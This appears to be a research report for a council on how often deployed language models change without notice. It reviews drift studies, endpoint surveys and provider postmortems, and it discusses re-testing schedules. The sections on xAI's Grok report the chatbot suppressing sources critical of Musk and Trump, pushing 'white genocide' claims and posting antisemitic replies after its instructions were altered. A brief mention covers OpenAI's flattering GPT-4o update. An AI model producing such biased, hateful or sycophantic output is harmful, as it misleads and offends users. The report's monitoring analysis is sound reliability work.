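How often language models change depends on which changes are counted. Counts of all changes, harmful changes and undisclosed changes can differ widely. For example, OpenAI's image bug was harmful but announced, and a host's undisclosed move to new chips is probably harmless. Each count also needs a unit, such as changes per endpoint per year or changes per upgrade.

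Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, show how much the definition of a change matters. Their monitor sends an endpoint 800 very short requests every few hours and compares the replies with a baseline. When the evidence of a difference is strong enough, it records a change and takes the latest replies as the new baseline. In November 2025 they monitored one open model, Kimi K2, on several hosts. The monitor recorded no changes at the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's maker, but recorded one at nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint. At that rate, it would record more than a thousand changes a year for DeepInfra. DeepInfra may just have spread requests over machines that behave differently, and Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not clearly distinguish a change from constant instability.

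### Early evidence, and GPT-4 in 2023

In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) tested commercial services that recognise speech, facial emotions or the sentiment of a text, running the same data through each service in April 2020 and April 2021. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of the 36 pairs of service and dataset. Chauvin and colleagues cite this as significant shifts in a third of the services, but the third refers to pairs. Most of these shifts were between 1 and 3 points, though Google's accuracy on one set of spoken digits changed by more than 20. Amazon's sentiment service improved on three sets of reviews and got worse on a fourth.

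Accuracy can also stay level while individual answers change. *HAPI* (2022), a record of AI services from 2020 to 2022, reports that Microsoft's emotion-recognition service changed 3% of its predictions on one set of faces with almost no effect on its accuracy.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), the best-known study of changes in language models, Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks. GPT-4 scored lower in June at saying whether a number was prime, and many readers took this as proof that it had got worse.

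In the study's first version, all 500 numbers were prime. A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and found that both versions of GPT-4 were mostly guessing. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Because the original test included only primes, this change in the usual answer looked like a severe loss of ability.

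Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The two results are probably compatible, because the critique used only composites with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. About four in five composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the March version could often recognise those as composite. The June version called about 99% of all the numbers composite, which gives a score of about 50% when half of them are prime. It had also stopped following the instruction to think step by step, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four. Anyone who relied on that instruction got worse answers, but the drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the model had lost an ability.

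Another decline came from a change of format. In March, 52% of GPT-4's answers to 50 programming problems ran and passed the tests without editing. In June only 10% did, because the new version put formatting marks around its code. When the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% of the March ones. The code had improved, but a customer whose software ran the replies directly would have seen more of them fail. The critique also accepts that a change in behaviour can break a product even if the model's abilities are intact.

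Chen and colleagues also checked how much of the change was random variation between runs. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to opinion questions between March and June, but when they ran the same version twice, only 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. On a US medical exam, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers changed, although its accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%.

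All these figures compare two snapshots that OpenAI had named and offered at the same time. They are evidence of what an upgrade can do, but not of how often providers change a model without announcing it.

### The survey of 189 endpoints

The closest thing to a rate of undisclosed change comes from Chauvin and colleagues, who used their log-probability test to check 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They could not follow every endpoint throughout, so the total was 42.8 endpoint-years (one endpoint watched for one year). They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint-year.

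Each hour, the survey compared an endpoint's latest 24 replies with the 24 before them. It counted a change only if the distance between the two sets was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. A distance of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically moved by a factor of about 2.7. This strict rule left out many of the small changes that the method can detect in a laboratory, and it could miss a model that shifted a little each day.

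The count may also be too high, because the researchers had no record of real changes to check the alarms against. No provider confirmed a change, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. One alarm probably came from a superficial change to a tokeniser, and two others duplicated changes on the paid version of the same endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues call the changes undisclosed but describe no systematic comparison with changelogs. Such a comparison might not settle the matter, since Abraham and Bucknall found that few changelogs cover changes in how existing models behave.

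The table gives the results for some of the providers. The confidence intervals are calculated from the published counts and assume that changes happen independently.

| Provider | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes | Changes per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 | 1.0–4.2 |
| Lambda | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 | 0.7–4.1 |
| Nebius | 8.2 | 7 | 0.9 | 0.3–1.8 |
| Chutes | 13.0 | 11 | 0.8 | 0.4–1.5 |
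| xAI | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.0–2.0 |
| OpenAI | 6.9 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0–0.5 |
| All ten | 42.8 | 37 | 0.86 | 0.6–1.2 |

The true intervals are probably wider, since one update by a provider can affect several endpoints at once. Even so, the absence of changes at OpenAI is unlikely to be luck, because at the average rate there would be only about a 0.3% chance of seeing none in 6.9 endpoint-years. DeepSeek also had no changes, but the researchers watched its single endpoint for only about a tenth of a year.

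Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because the survey spent more time monitoring them. If the endpoints at OpenAI, xAI and Azure all served closed models, closed models made up about a quarter of the monitoring time. The rates would then be about 1.1 changes a year per endpoint for open models and 0.3 for closed ones.

The survey covered only endpoints that return log-probabilities, and most endpoints do not. Chutes and Nebius supplied more than half of the endpoints surveyed, and Anthropic and Google supplied none. The team's later method, based on border inputs, would allow a broader survey.

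### Variation under one name

*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti, 2026) repeatedly tested four OpenAI models over 18 months on predicting the band gaps of the same compounds (a band gap helps determine how well a material conducts electricity). Each model's error differed from its own average by up to 9% for GPT-4, 13% for a fine-tuned model, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o.

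Venugopal and colleagues trace the 43% to a change of endpoint on 20 November 2024. They call the update undocumented but cite OpenAI as their source for it, so OpenAI may have announced it. The other figures are hard to interpret because a maximum tends to grow with the number of checks, and the researchers do not report how much the error varied between repeated tests on the same day. The 9% could therefore be ordinary variation.

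In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) proposes that testers run an unchanged model twice to measure the noise, and also state how small a change their test can reliably detect. None of the several studies of deployed models that Kaplan reviewed stated this. In one of them, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. This is worrying, but two tests cannot establish how often such changes happen.

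Test settings can also hide a change. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the advice had been harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose.

**Daily and weekly cycles.** Some users suspect that models give worse answers at busy times. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026), Tschisgale and Wulff tested this by asking a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours, from August to October 2025. The 6,930 answers showed no long-term trend. The researchers used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into regular waves, and found six that were statistically significant, with periods between 8.6 hours and 7.3 days. They calculated that these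 waves explain 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages and produce a swing of 14 points on a 100-point scale.

The evidence for these cycles looks weak. No wave had a period of 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that the daily rhythm varies over the week, which would produce waves of 21.0 and 28.0 hours, but they found 21.0 and 30.9. They also tested about 87 frequencies, each at a 5% threshold, so about four would pass by chance.

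The total variation also suggests that any cycle was small. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model never changed and its answers were independent, averages of ten would have a variance of 0.26²/10, or about 0.0068. The published figures imply an actual variance of about 0.0069, so a cycle could explain almost none of it. Chauvin and colleagues also detected no change in this snapshot between June and December 2025, although a comparison of 24-hour periods would average out a daily cycle.

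In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) tested chat products rather than APIs. Twice a day for 30 days, starting on 13 September 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 actions of US presidents from −5 to +5 and 15 possible reforms from 1 to 5.

Two runs on the same day gave scores for the presidents' actions that differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, depending on the chatbot. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. This increase most likely came from the order of the list rather than from drift, because Vasilyev shuffled the list every day but used the same order for both of that day's runs, and one more day of news can hardly alter a judgment of something a president did years ago. As the gap between runs widened from one day to 25, the difference grew by only another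 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral's chatbot, whose service changed halfway through the month.

Vasilyev identified three changes in the services:

- **Mistral:** on 27 September the account moved to a new interface. The chatbot's average confidence in its scores for the actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and its comments on them became almost three times as long. Mistral had announced the move but did not say which model was behind the new version.
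- **Claude Sonnet 5:** on six days it said that its knowledge ended in August 2026 instead of January. On those days its comments were about 16% longer and it expected less from the reforms.
- **Claude Opus 5:** on five days in the week before its successor appeared, it gave far more scores of zero (8% or 14%, depending on the effort setting, compared with at most 2.5% otherwise). Anthropic's published system prompt had not changed, and Vasilyev could not find the cause.

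Three changes in four services over 30 days is a rate of about nine per service per year, roughly ten times the rate in the endpoint survey. Chat products may well change more often, since they have more layers for a provider to adjust. But three events are too few for a reliable rate, and Vasilyev picked out the unusual Opus days by looking through the data. Sonnet switched back and forth, which could count as one change or as six.

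### Changes on upgrade

When an organisation moves to a new version, it expects the model to change but may still assume that earlier test results apply. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption in *The Moving Target* across three generations of four open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma), which gave eight upgrades. They ran five tests of truthfulness, bias and safety on each version, with 200 questions per test and three ways of wording the prompts. They count each upgrade on each test as one "transition", for a total of 40.

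Scores moved by an average of 8.0 points, up or down, compared with about 2.2 points expected from chance. The largest fall was in truthfulness, from 51.3% to 24.7%, between Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5. The largest rise was on a test of social bias, from 30.3% to 65.0%, between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3.

Fan and colleagues describe 19 of the 40 transitions, or 47.5%, as regressions, but they count any fall in the score, however small. If two versions were equally good, the score would fall by chance about half the time. A stricter threshold of 6 points, or about two standard errors, leaves four clear declines, three of them in Qwen, and 15 clear improvements.

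The study is good evidence that an organisation should test a new version rather than rely on the old version's scores. Its exact figures may not apply to current hosted models, because the models it tested were small and compressed to four bits. Four of the five tests were also non-standard versions, and two of those used rough substitutes for expert labels.

### Which figures can be compared

| Study | What the researchers counted | Period | How much changed |
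|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2021 | 36 pairs of a service and a dataset | April 2020 to April 2021 | Accuracy moved by more than 1 point in 12 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4's answers to a medical exam | Two named versions, March and June 2023 | 12.2% of answers; accuracy fell by about 4 points |
| Chauvin and colleagues | Abrupt shifts in probabilities on 189 endpoints | 42.8 endpoint-years in 2025 | 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint-year |
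| Venugopal and colleagues | Prediction error of four models | 18 months | Largest departure from the average was 9% to 43% |
| Tschisgale and Wulff | Scores of one snapshot on one question | About three months in 2025 | No trend; a reported 14-point cycle, on weak evidence |
| Vasilyev | Judgments by five chatbot configurations | 30 days in 2026 | Slow drift of 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral; three service changes |
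| Fan and colleagues | Eight upgrades on five tests each | One upgrade at a time | Average shift of 8.0 points; 19 of 40 scores fell |

The endpoint survey used the same prompt and alarm rule for every provider, so its rates can be compared across providers, though their intervals are wide. The studies of GPT-4 in 2023 and of open models in 2026 can be loosely compared, since both measured how much scores change between named versions, but neither shows how often a customer will face such a change. DeepSeek's alias had about six documented releases a year, so a customer using it would meet an announced upgrade about seven times as often as an average endpoint in the survey had a suspected silent change.

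The 2021 figure of 12 in 36 and the 2025 figure of 0.86 a year cannot be compared. The earlier survey ran one test in each year, so it would count several updates as a single change and miss any update that the provider reversed before the second test. The later survey could detect each abrupt shift separately, but did not measure whether accuracy had changed.

None of these studies measured how many harmful, undisclosed changes a deployed system undergoes in a year, which the council most needs to know. To find out, someone would have to run quality tests frequently on many systems. A project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day but, according to Chauvin and colleagues, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Marginlab's tracker continues, but follows only one company's programming agent.

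For now, the council could use the survey's rate as a rough guide. At 0.86 changes a year, a three-month pilot has about a 19% chance of including at least one abrupt change to the model, harmful or not. At the rate seen at Fireworks, the chance is about 42%.

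## Published failures and how they were noticed

Outsiders can count abrupt changes by surveying endpoints, but they cannot tell from a survey what caused the changes or whether anyone got worse answers. Providers can determine both, and they have published accounts of a few failures with causes, dates and sometimes the tests that a faulty change had passed. These accounts come from the companies responsible for the failures, and outsiders can rarely check them.

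### Three faults at Anthropic in August 2025

Anthropic serves its Claude models through its own API, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, on three families of chips. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

**Misrouted requests.** On 5 August, Anthropic's software began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a coming feature, which would let the model take in a million tokens at once. Short requests got worse answers there. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to load balancing (how the service spreads requests over its servers) that unintentionally sent more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Bedrock the share peaked at 0.18%.

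The fault affected a larger share of users than of messages. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If each message were routed independently, even a 0.8% error rate would give someone who sends 45 messages a 30% chance of this. But the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got a run of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong.

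**Corrupted output.** On 25 August, engineers introduced a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally caused the models to give a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. The reply to an English question might have a Thai word in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

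**A compiler fault.** To choose each token, the software finds the most probable candidates, and on TPUs it does this across many chips. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chips, converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. Parts of the calculation could then give different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped. Engineers had found this problem in December 2024 and added a workaround.

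In late August 2025, Anthropic's engineers rewrote the code to remove the cause of an earlier fault and took out the workaround for it. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault, in which a fast, approximate method of finding the top candidates could pick entirely wrong ones, depending on the batch size and the model's configuration. The same prompt could therefore work once and fail the next time, and the fault behaved differently when engineers switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports consistent with the fault.

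### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks by engineers, and releases them to small canary groups first. Users began to complain in early August, but the company could not tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with the load-balancing change.

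Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a programming test has a pass rate of 58%, and that tasks sent to the wrong servers pass only 8% of the time. If 0.8% of tasks are misrouted, the overall pass rate falls by 0.4 points. A tester would need about 240,000 runs before the change and another 240,000 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. If 16% are misrouted, the pass rate falls by 8 points, and about 600 runs before and 600 after would be enough. On these numbers, no affordable test of average quality would have worked in the first three weeks. Checking which kind of server each request reached might have exposed the fault without scoring any answers.

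Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes. A programming agent may write a syntax error, correct it when the code fails, and then pass the test. A suite that scores only the final result records a success, even though the user waited longer and paid for more tokens.

Privacy rules slowed the investigation. They limit when engineers can read conversations, especially ones users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the replies people were complaining about. The symptoms also differed between platforms, which made the reports look like random noise.

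Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live service. The character test takes little work because software can detect Thai script in an English reply with a fixed rule.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Complaints about Claude Code grew again from early March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software around the models. The API was unaffected, so an organisation that tested only the API would have found nothing wrong.

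**Lower reasoning effort.** On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium. It did so because some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. A message in the product explained the change. Anthropic's tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence" at medium effort, with much shorter waits. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on the default. The company reversed the change on 7 April.

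InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) counts this among the changes that internal evaluations failed to catch. That seems wrong, because the evaluations had measured the loss before launch. Anthropic misjudged how much its customers would mind. It also maintains in the same postmortem that it never intentionally degrades its models. The weights stayed the same, but Anthropic had chosen to let the deployed system give slightly worse answers by default in exchange for speed.

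Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made each edit. On 26 March, engineers tried to make sessions that had been idle for more than an hour cheaper and faster to resume by clearing their old reasoning once. A caching bug made the software clear it again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, so it became forgetful and repeated itself.

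The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and trial use by staff. The bug appeared only in stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. It later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 missed it.

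On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

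Outside testers were unlikely to detect a loss of that size so quickly. Marginlab's tracker would complete 200 runs in four days, which gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

Some users gathered their own evidence. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent had shifted from researching before it edited towards editing straight away. Counts of actions are better evidence than an impression that the model has got worse, and the pattern fits the causes that Anthropic later gave. Laurenzo also measured a decline in reasoning, but this is harder to interpret because Anthropic had changed how the program displays reasoning, which may have affected what the files recorded.

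### Altered instructions for Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's company, later disowned at least three changes made in 2025 to the instructions for its chatbot, Grok. In February, an employee told Grok to ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation, an xAI engineering lead said. The company reversed this once users pointed it out, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*.

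At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on the social network X. The bot started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated topics such as business software. In a statement reprinted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the change unauthorised and said it had bypassed the usual review. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users discovered the fault and that it lasted a few hours. xAI promised to publish its prompts, prevent unreviewed edits and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

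Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update to code that runs before the model had added a set of outdated instructions at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok therefore tended to answer hateful posts with hateful replies. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning. According to the copy of xAI's statement in *groks instructies*, they switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update.

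xAI says that it normally tests each new model alone and then connected to the bot, with the bot's own system prompt and a range of simulated users. It does not say whether the update of 7 July went through such tests. A test of the intended prompt would have missed the problem anyway, because the code added the old instructions to it. Publishing a prompt has the same weakness: readers can check the published text but not what other software adds before the model receives it.

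### OpenAI's status notices

OpenAI has also acknowledged declines in quality, usually in much less detail. On 15 May 2026 it opened a notice about reports of GPT-5.5 "performing worse for some users". It applied a remedy about eight hours later and declared the incident over on 17 May, according to an outage tracker's copy of the notice (Pingoru, *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation*, 2026). Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming agent Codex, said the team had fixed two issues that could explain a decline over roughly the previous 48 hours (quoted in Editor J, *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, 2026). Sottiaux did not describe the issues, and no postmortem followed.

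The record can mislead anyone who collects such incidents automatically. Pingoru's summary lists 00:15 on 17 May as both the start and the end of the incident, but the updates below it begin on 15 May.

Two notices from October 2026 give even less detail. Pingoru's *Degraded performance in GPT-6.1 Sol Work mode* (2026) copies OpenAI's 13 October notice about Codex and ChatGPT's Work mode. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), from 27 October, lists three parts of the API. Neither opening entry gives a cause or a symptom, and "degraded performance" can mean slow replies as well as bad ones. The notices are therefore weak evidence that answers got worse.

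Published accounts of outages are more detailed than those of poor answers. OpenAI's (2026) write-up of the disruption of 25 July 2026 gives the start and end of two periods of errors to the minute and names a configuration update as the cause. The difference is partly due to the fact that failed requests leave errors in a log and poor answers do not.

### Days from start to fix

| Change | Began | First fix | Time | Who noticed |
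|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 days | Users |
| Claude: corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days | Anthropic, while investigating complaints |
| Claude: compiler fault | 25 or 26 August 2025 (Anthropic gives both) | 4 September | 9 or 10 days | Anthropic for Haiku 3.5; user reports pointed to Opus 3 |
| Claude Code: lower effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days | Users, after an announcement |
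| Claude Code: caching bug | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days | Users |
| Claude Code: length limit | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days | Anthropic, in broader tests |
| Grok: South Africa prompt | 14 May 2025 | Not given | A few hours | Users |
| Grok: outdated instructions | 7 July 2025 | 8 July (switched off) | 16 hours | xAI reports that it observed the replies |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | About 14 May 2026 | 16 May | About 2 days | Users |

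These times are longer than the detection delays because they include finding the cause and fixing it. For example, Anthropic opened its 2025 investigation roughly three weeks after the misrouting began and deployed the first fix about a week later. The fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own services and Vertex AI until 16 September, 42 days after the misrouting began, and it had still not reached Bedrock. Anthropic already knew about the effort setting, so the 34 days measure how long it took to change its mind.

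Developers responded fastest when a single reply was enough to expose the fault and many people could see it. Anyone could recognise the fault in Grok's offensive posts on a public network. A Thai word in an English answer is just as obvious, but such words appeared rarely and in private conversations, and the fault lasted eight days. Misrouting and lost reasoning made answers only somewhat worse, so a user had to see many of them before suspecting a fault. The length limit might have lasted much longer than four days if Anthropic had not already been investigating other complaints.

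### What user complaints are worth

Users complained before Anthropic confirmed a problem in both of its episodes, and user feedback also helped OpenAI recognise the problem with its flattering GPT-4o update. Users try far more kinds of task than any test suite covers, and they use the whole deployed system.

But complaints also follow launches where nobody has established a fault. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and within days much of the online praise had turned into complaints that the model had become less intelligent. *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, says this happens to some degree after every major release. It suggests a shortage of computing power or deliberate limits as possible causes, and says that many Chinese users had their requests sent to weaker models. Some users reported an improvement after an app update. The article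 gives no measurements but recommends a web page that tries to identify the model from the random numbers it picks, much like the tests that Miao and colleagues use on resellers. Such a test might detect a substituted model but cannot show that the right model has got worse.

An earlier wave of complaints followed OpenAI's launch of the model gpt-5-codex on 15 September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team investigated them. The team had seen no immediate sign of trouble in its own use of the product or in its main statistics. It moved all of OpenAI's staff to the setup that customers had, sorted through more than 100 reports a day, and tested each type of hardware and every recent version of the program. It found several small faults but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make replies switch language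 in mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

The team also found that Codex users were connecting more outside tools, and that a growing share of sessions were getting so long that the program replaced the conversation with a summary. Accuracy falls each time this happens. A user could therefore be right that results had got worse even if the model had not changed.

Chance can also make an unchanged model seem to get worse. Suppose a model completes 70% of a user's tasks. About one user in six will see it succeed on all of the first five, and may conclude that it almost never fails. On the next five tasks, that user should expect one or two failures. If the most impressed users also post the most during launch week, widespread disappointment will follow.

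A surge in complaints is weak evidence of a fault if surges are also common without one. Suppose a fault occurs in 10% of months, and complaints surge in 90% of the months with a fault and in 50% of the others. A surge then raises the probability of a fault only from 10% to 17%. Specific reports are much stronger evidence. If users report stray Thai words in 30% of the months with a fault and in 0.1% of the others, such a report raises the probability to 97%.

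Most of the evidence in *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, is of the weaker kind. The user who started it admits the complaint is subjective. After a reply announced a fix, several users still saw no improvement, and one could not tell whether anything had changed. That user later asked a rival model, Claude Opus 4.8, to review GPT-5.5's work, and took its criticism as confirmation. The review may have found real mistakes, but it could not show that GPT-5.5 would have avoided them a month earlier.

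A tester needs replies from before the suspected change to tell a real decline from fading novelty. The council could rerun enquiries saved from the assistant's first weeks and have advisers score the old and new replies without knowing which are which. If the scores match, the assistant has probably not got worse on those enquiries, and the advisers' expectations or workload may have changed instead.

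A staggered rollout offers another way to tell a fault from fading novelty. A fault affects new and experienced users from the same date, while novelty fades some weeks after each person starts. If satisfaction falls in all the council's offices in the same week, although they adopted the assistant in different months, that suggests a problem with the system or something else that changed for everyone, such as the benefit rules. If satisfaction falls about six weeks after each office starts, novelty is the more likely explanation.

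Complaints are least useful where users cannot recognise a bad answer. A programmer sees the code fail, but a claimant wrongly told that they are not eligible may not apply. One commenter quoted by InfoQ says that a drop in quality in automated work can also go unnoticed until several tasks later.

### Which failures get published

A failure appears in the public record only if somebody notices it, the provider finds the cause, and the provider decides to publish. If each of these three steps happened half the time, the record would contain one failure in eight. The real proportions are unknown. No provider confirmed any of the suspected changes reported in the endpoint survey, so none of them would be in a list like the one above.

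The selection affects which failures we know about as well as how many. Programming agents appear often in the record, probably because their users work with them all day, can check the results and discuss them in public. A similar fault in a system that answers a few hundred benefit enquiries a week might never attract attention. Companies that publish detailed postmortems also look less reliable than companies that publish nothing. Anthropic accounts for six of the nine rows in the table, which is not evidence that its systems fail more often than OpenAI's or xAI's.

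The delays in the table are probably shorter than is typical, because a fault that nobody has noticed has no end date and cannot be included. The median of the nine cases is eight days, which would be too optimistic an estimate of how long an organisation would need to discover and fix its own fault, particularly if its users cannot judge the answers they get.

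## When to re-test, and what to do with a bad result

An organisation can run its own tests rather than wait for its provider to notice a fault. Unless a rule or contract sets the timing, it can test on a fixed schedule, after particular events, or continuously on live traffic.

### Three ways to time a re-test

| When the organisation tests | What this catches well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
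| By the calendar, such as every Monday | Silent updates and slow declines | Faults that start and end between two tests |
| On a trigger: a new version, a new prompt, a new user group or a rise in complaints | Regressions from known changes, often before they reach users | Changes that nobody announces or thinks worth testing |
| Continuously, on live traffic | Short-lived faults, and faults in requests unlike any test case | Wrong answers that look right |

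The fault that Anthropic introduced in Claude Code on 26 January 2026 lasted about two days. A weekly test would have had only a two-in-seven chance of running during that time, and a smaller chance of detecting the fault.

A rule to re-test after every important change works only if someone recognises that a change is important. The load-balancing change that made Anthropic's misrouting much worse in August 2025 was routine, so the rule would probably not have covered it. A new user group is also easy to overlook, because nothing in the system has changed. Complaints can reveal a fault whose cause nobody knows, but claimants rarely complain about wrong advice that they believe.

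Software can check every live reply for stray characters or a missing link, and a model judge can score a sample, but there is usually no correct answer to compare a reply with. Scores can also fall because the enquiries got harder, so the council should rerun its fixed test suite before concluding that the assistant has got worse.

NIST's AI 800-4 leaves open how often organisations should re-test deployed AI systems. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on asked whether the frequency should depend on time, events or both, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The publication also raises the questions of what should trigger a new evaluation and when an organisation can stop re-evaluating a model.

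Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, give a more definite answer. They work for the consultancy Thoughtworks and recommend both a schedule and triggers:

| Trigger | What to test | What to do if results get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Each prompt in the system, on its own test cases | Flag any prompt whose score falls by more than 5% over seven days |
| New model version | All prompts and the whole system | Block the new version until the prompts meet their baseline again |
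| Changed prompt | That prompt and any that depend on its output | Fix the prompt before adopting it |
| Incident in live use | The affected prompt and the parts that feed it | Find where the fault began and add the case to the suite |

This is professional advice, and no experiment compares it with other schedules. How often the 5% rule gives a false alarm also depends on how the tester applies it. If a prompt passes 90% of its 100 test cases, chance alone will produce a fall of 5 points about 12% of the time when the tester compares one day with another a week earlier. When the tester compares two weekly averages, this falls to about 0.1%, assuming the runs are independent.

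### Weighing delay against cost

The right interval depends on how much harm a fault does each day and how likely a test is to catch it. If a fault starts at a random time, the first test comes half an interval later on average. If each run catches the fault with probability *p*, independently of the others, the tester needs 1/*p* runs on average:

expected delay = interval × (1/*p* − 1/2)

Suppose a fault affects 2% of a million daily requests, or 20,000 replies a day, and each test run has a 50% chance of catching it. The expected delay before detection is 1.5 times the interval between runs. With weekly runs, that is 10.5 days and 210,000 faulty replies. With daily runs, it is 1.5 days and 30,000 faulty replies, but testing costs seven times as much.

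Splitting the weekly run into seven smaller ones shortens the wait between runs without increasing the total amount of testing, but each run has less statistical power. Suppose the test compares an average score with the baseline and gives a false alarm in 5% of runs. A fault that the weekly run has a 50% chance of detecting lowers the score by 1.64 standard errors. A run one-seventh the size has a standard error √7 times as large, so the same fault lowers the score by only 0.62 standard errors.

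| Schedule | Chance that a run catches the fault | Expected delay | Faulty replies | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run every week | 50% | 10.5 days | 210,000 | 20 weeks |
| Full run every day | 50% | 1.5 days | 30,000 | 20 days |
| One-seventh of a run every day | 15% | 6 days | 120,000 | 20 days |
| The same, with a stricter threshold | 3% | 29 days | 580,000 | 20 weeks |

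The small daily runs produce false alarms seven times as often as the weekly run, so they seem better only if false alarms are ignored. If the tester tightens the threshold to bring false alarms back to one in 20 weeks, the expected delay is almost three times as long as with the weekly run. A CUSUM chart would reduce the delay to about 12 days, which is still no better than testing once a week.

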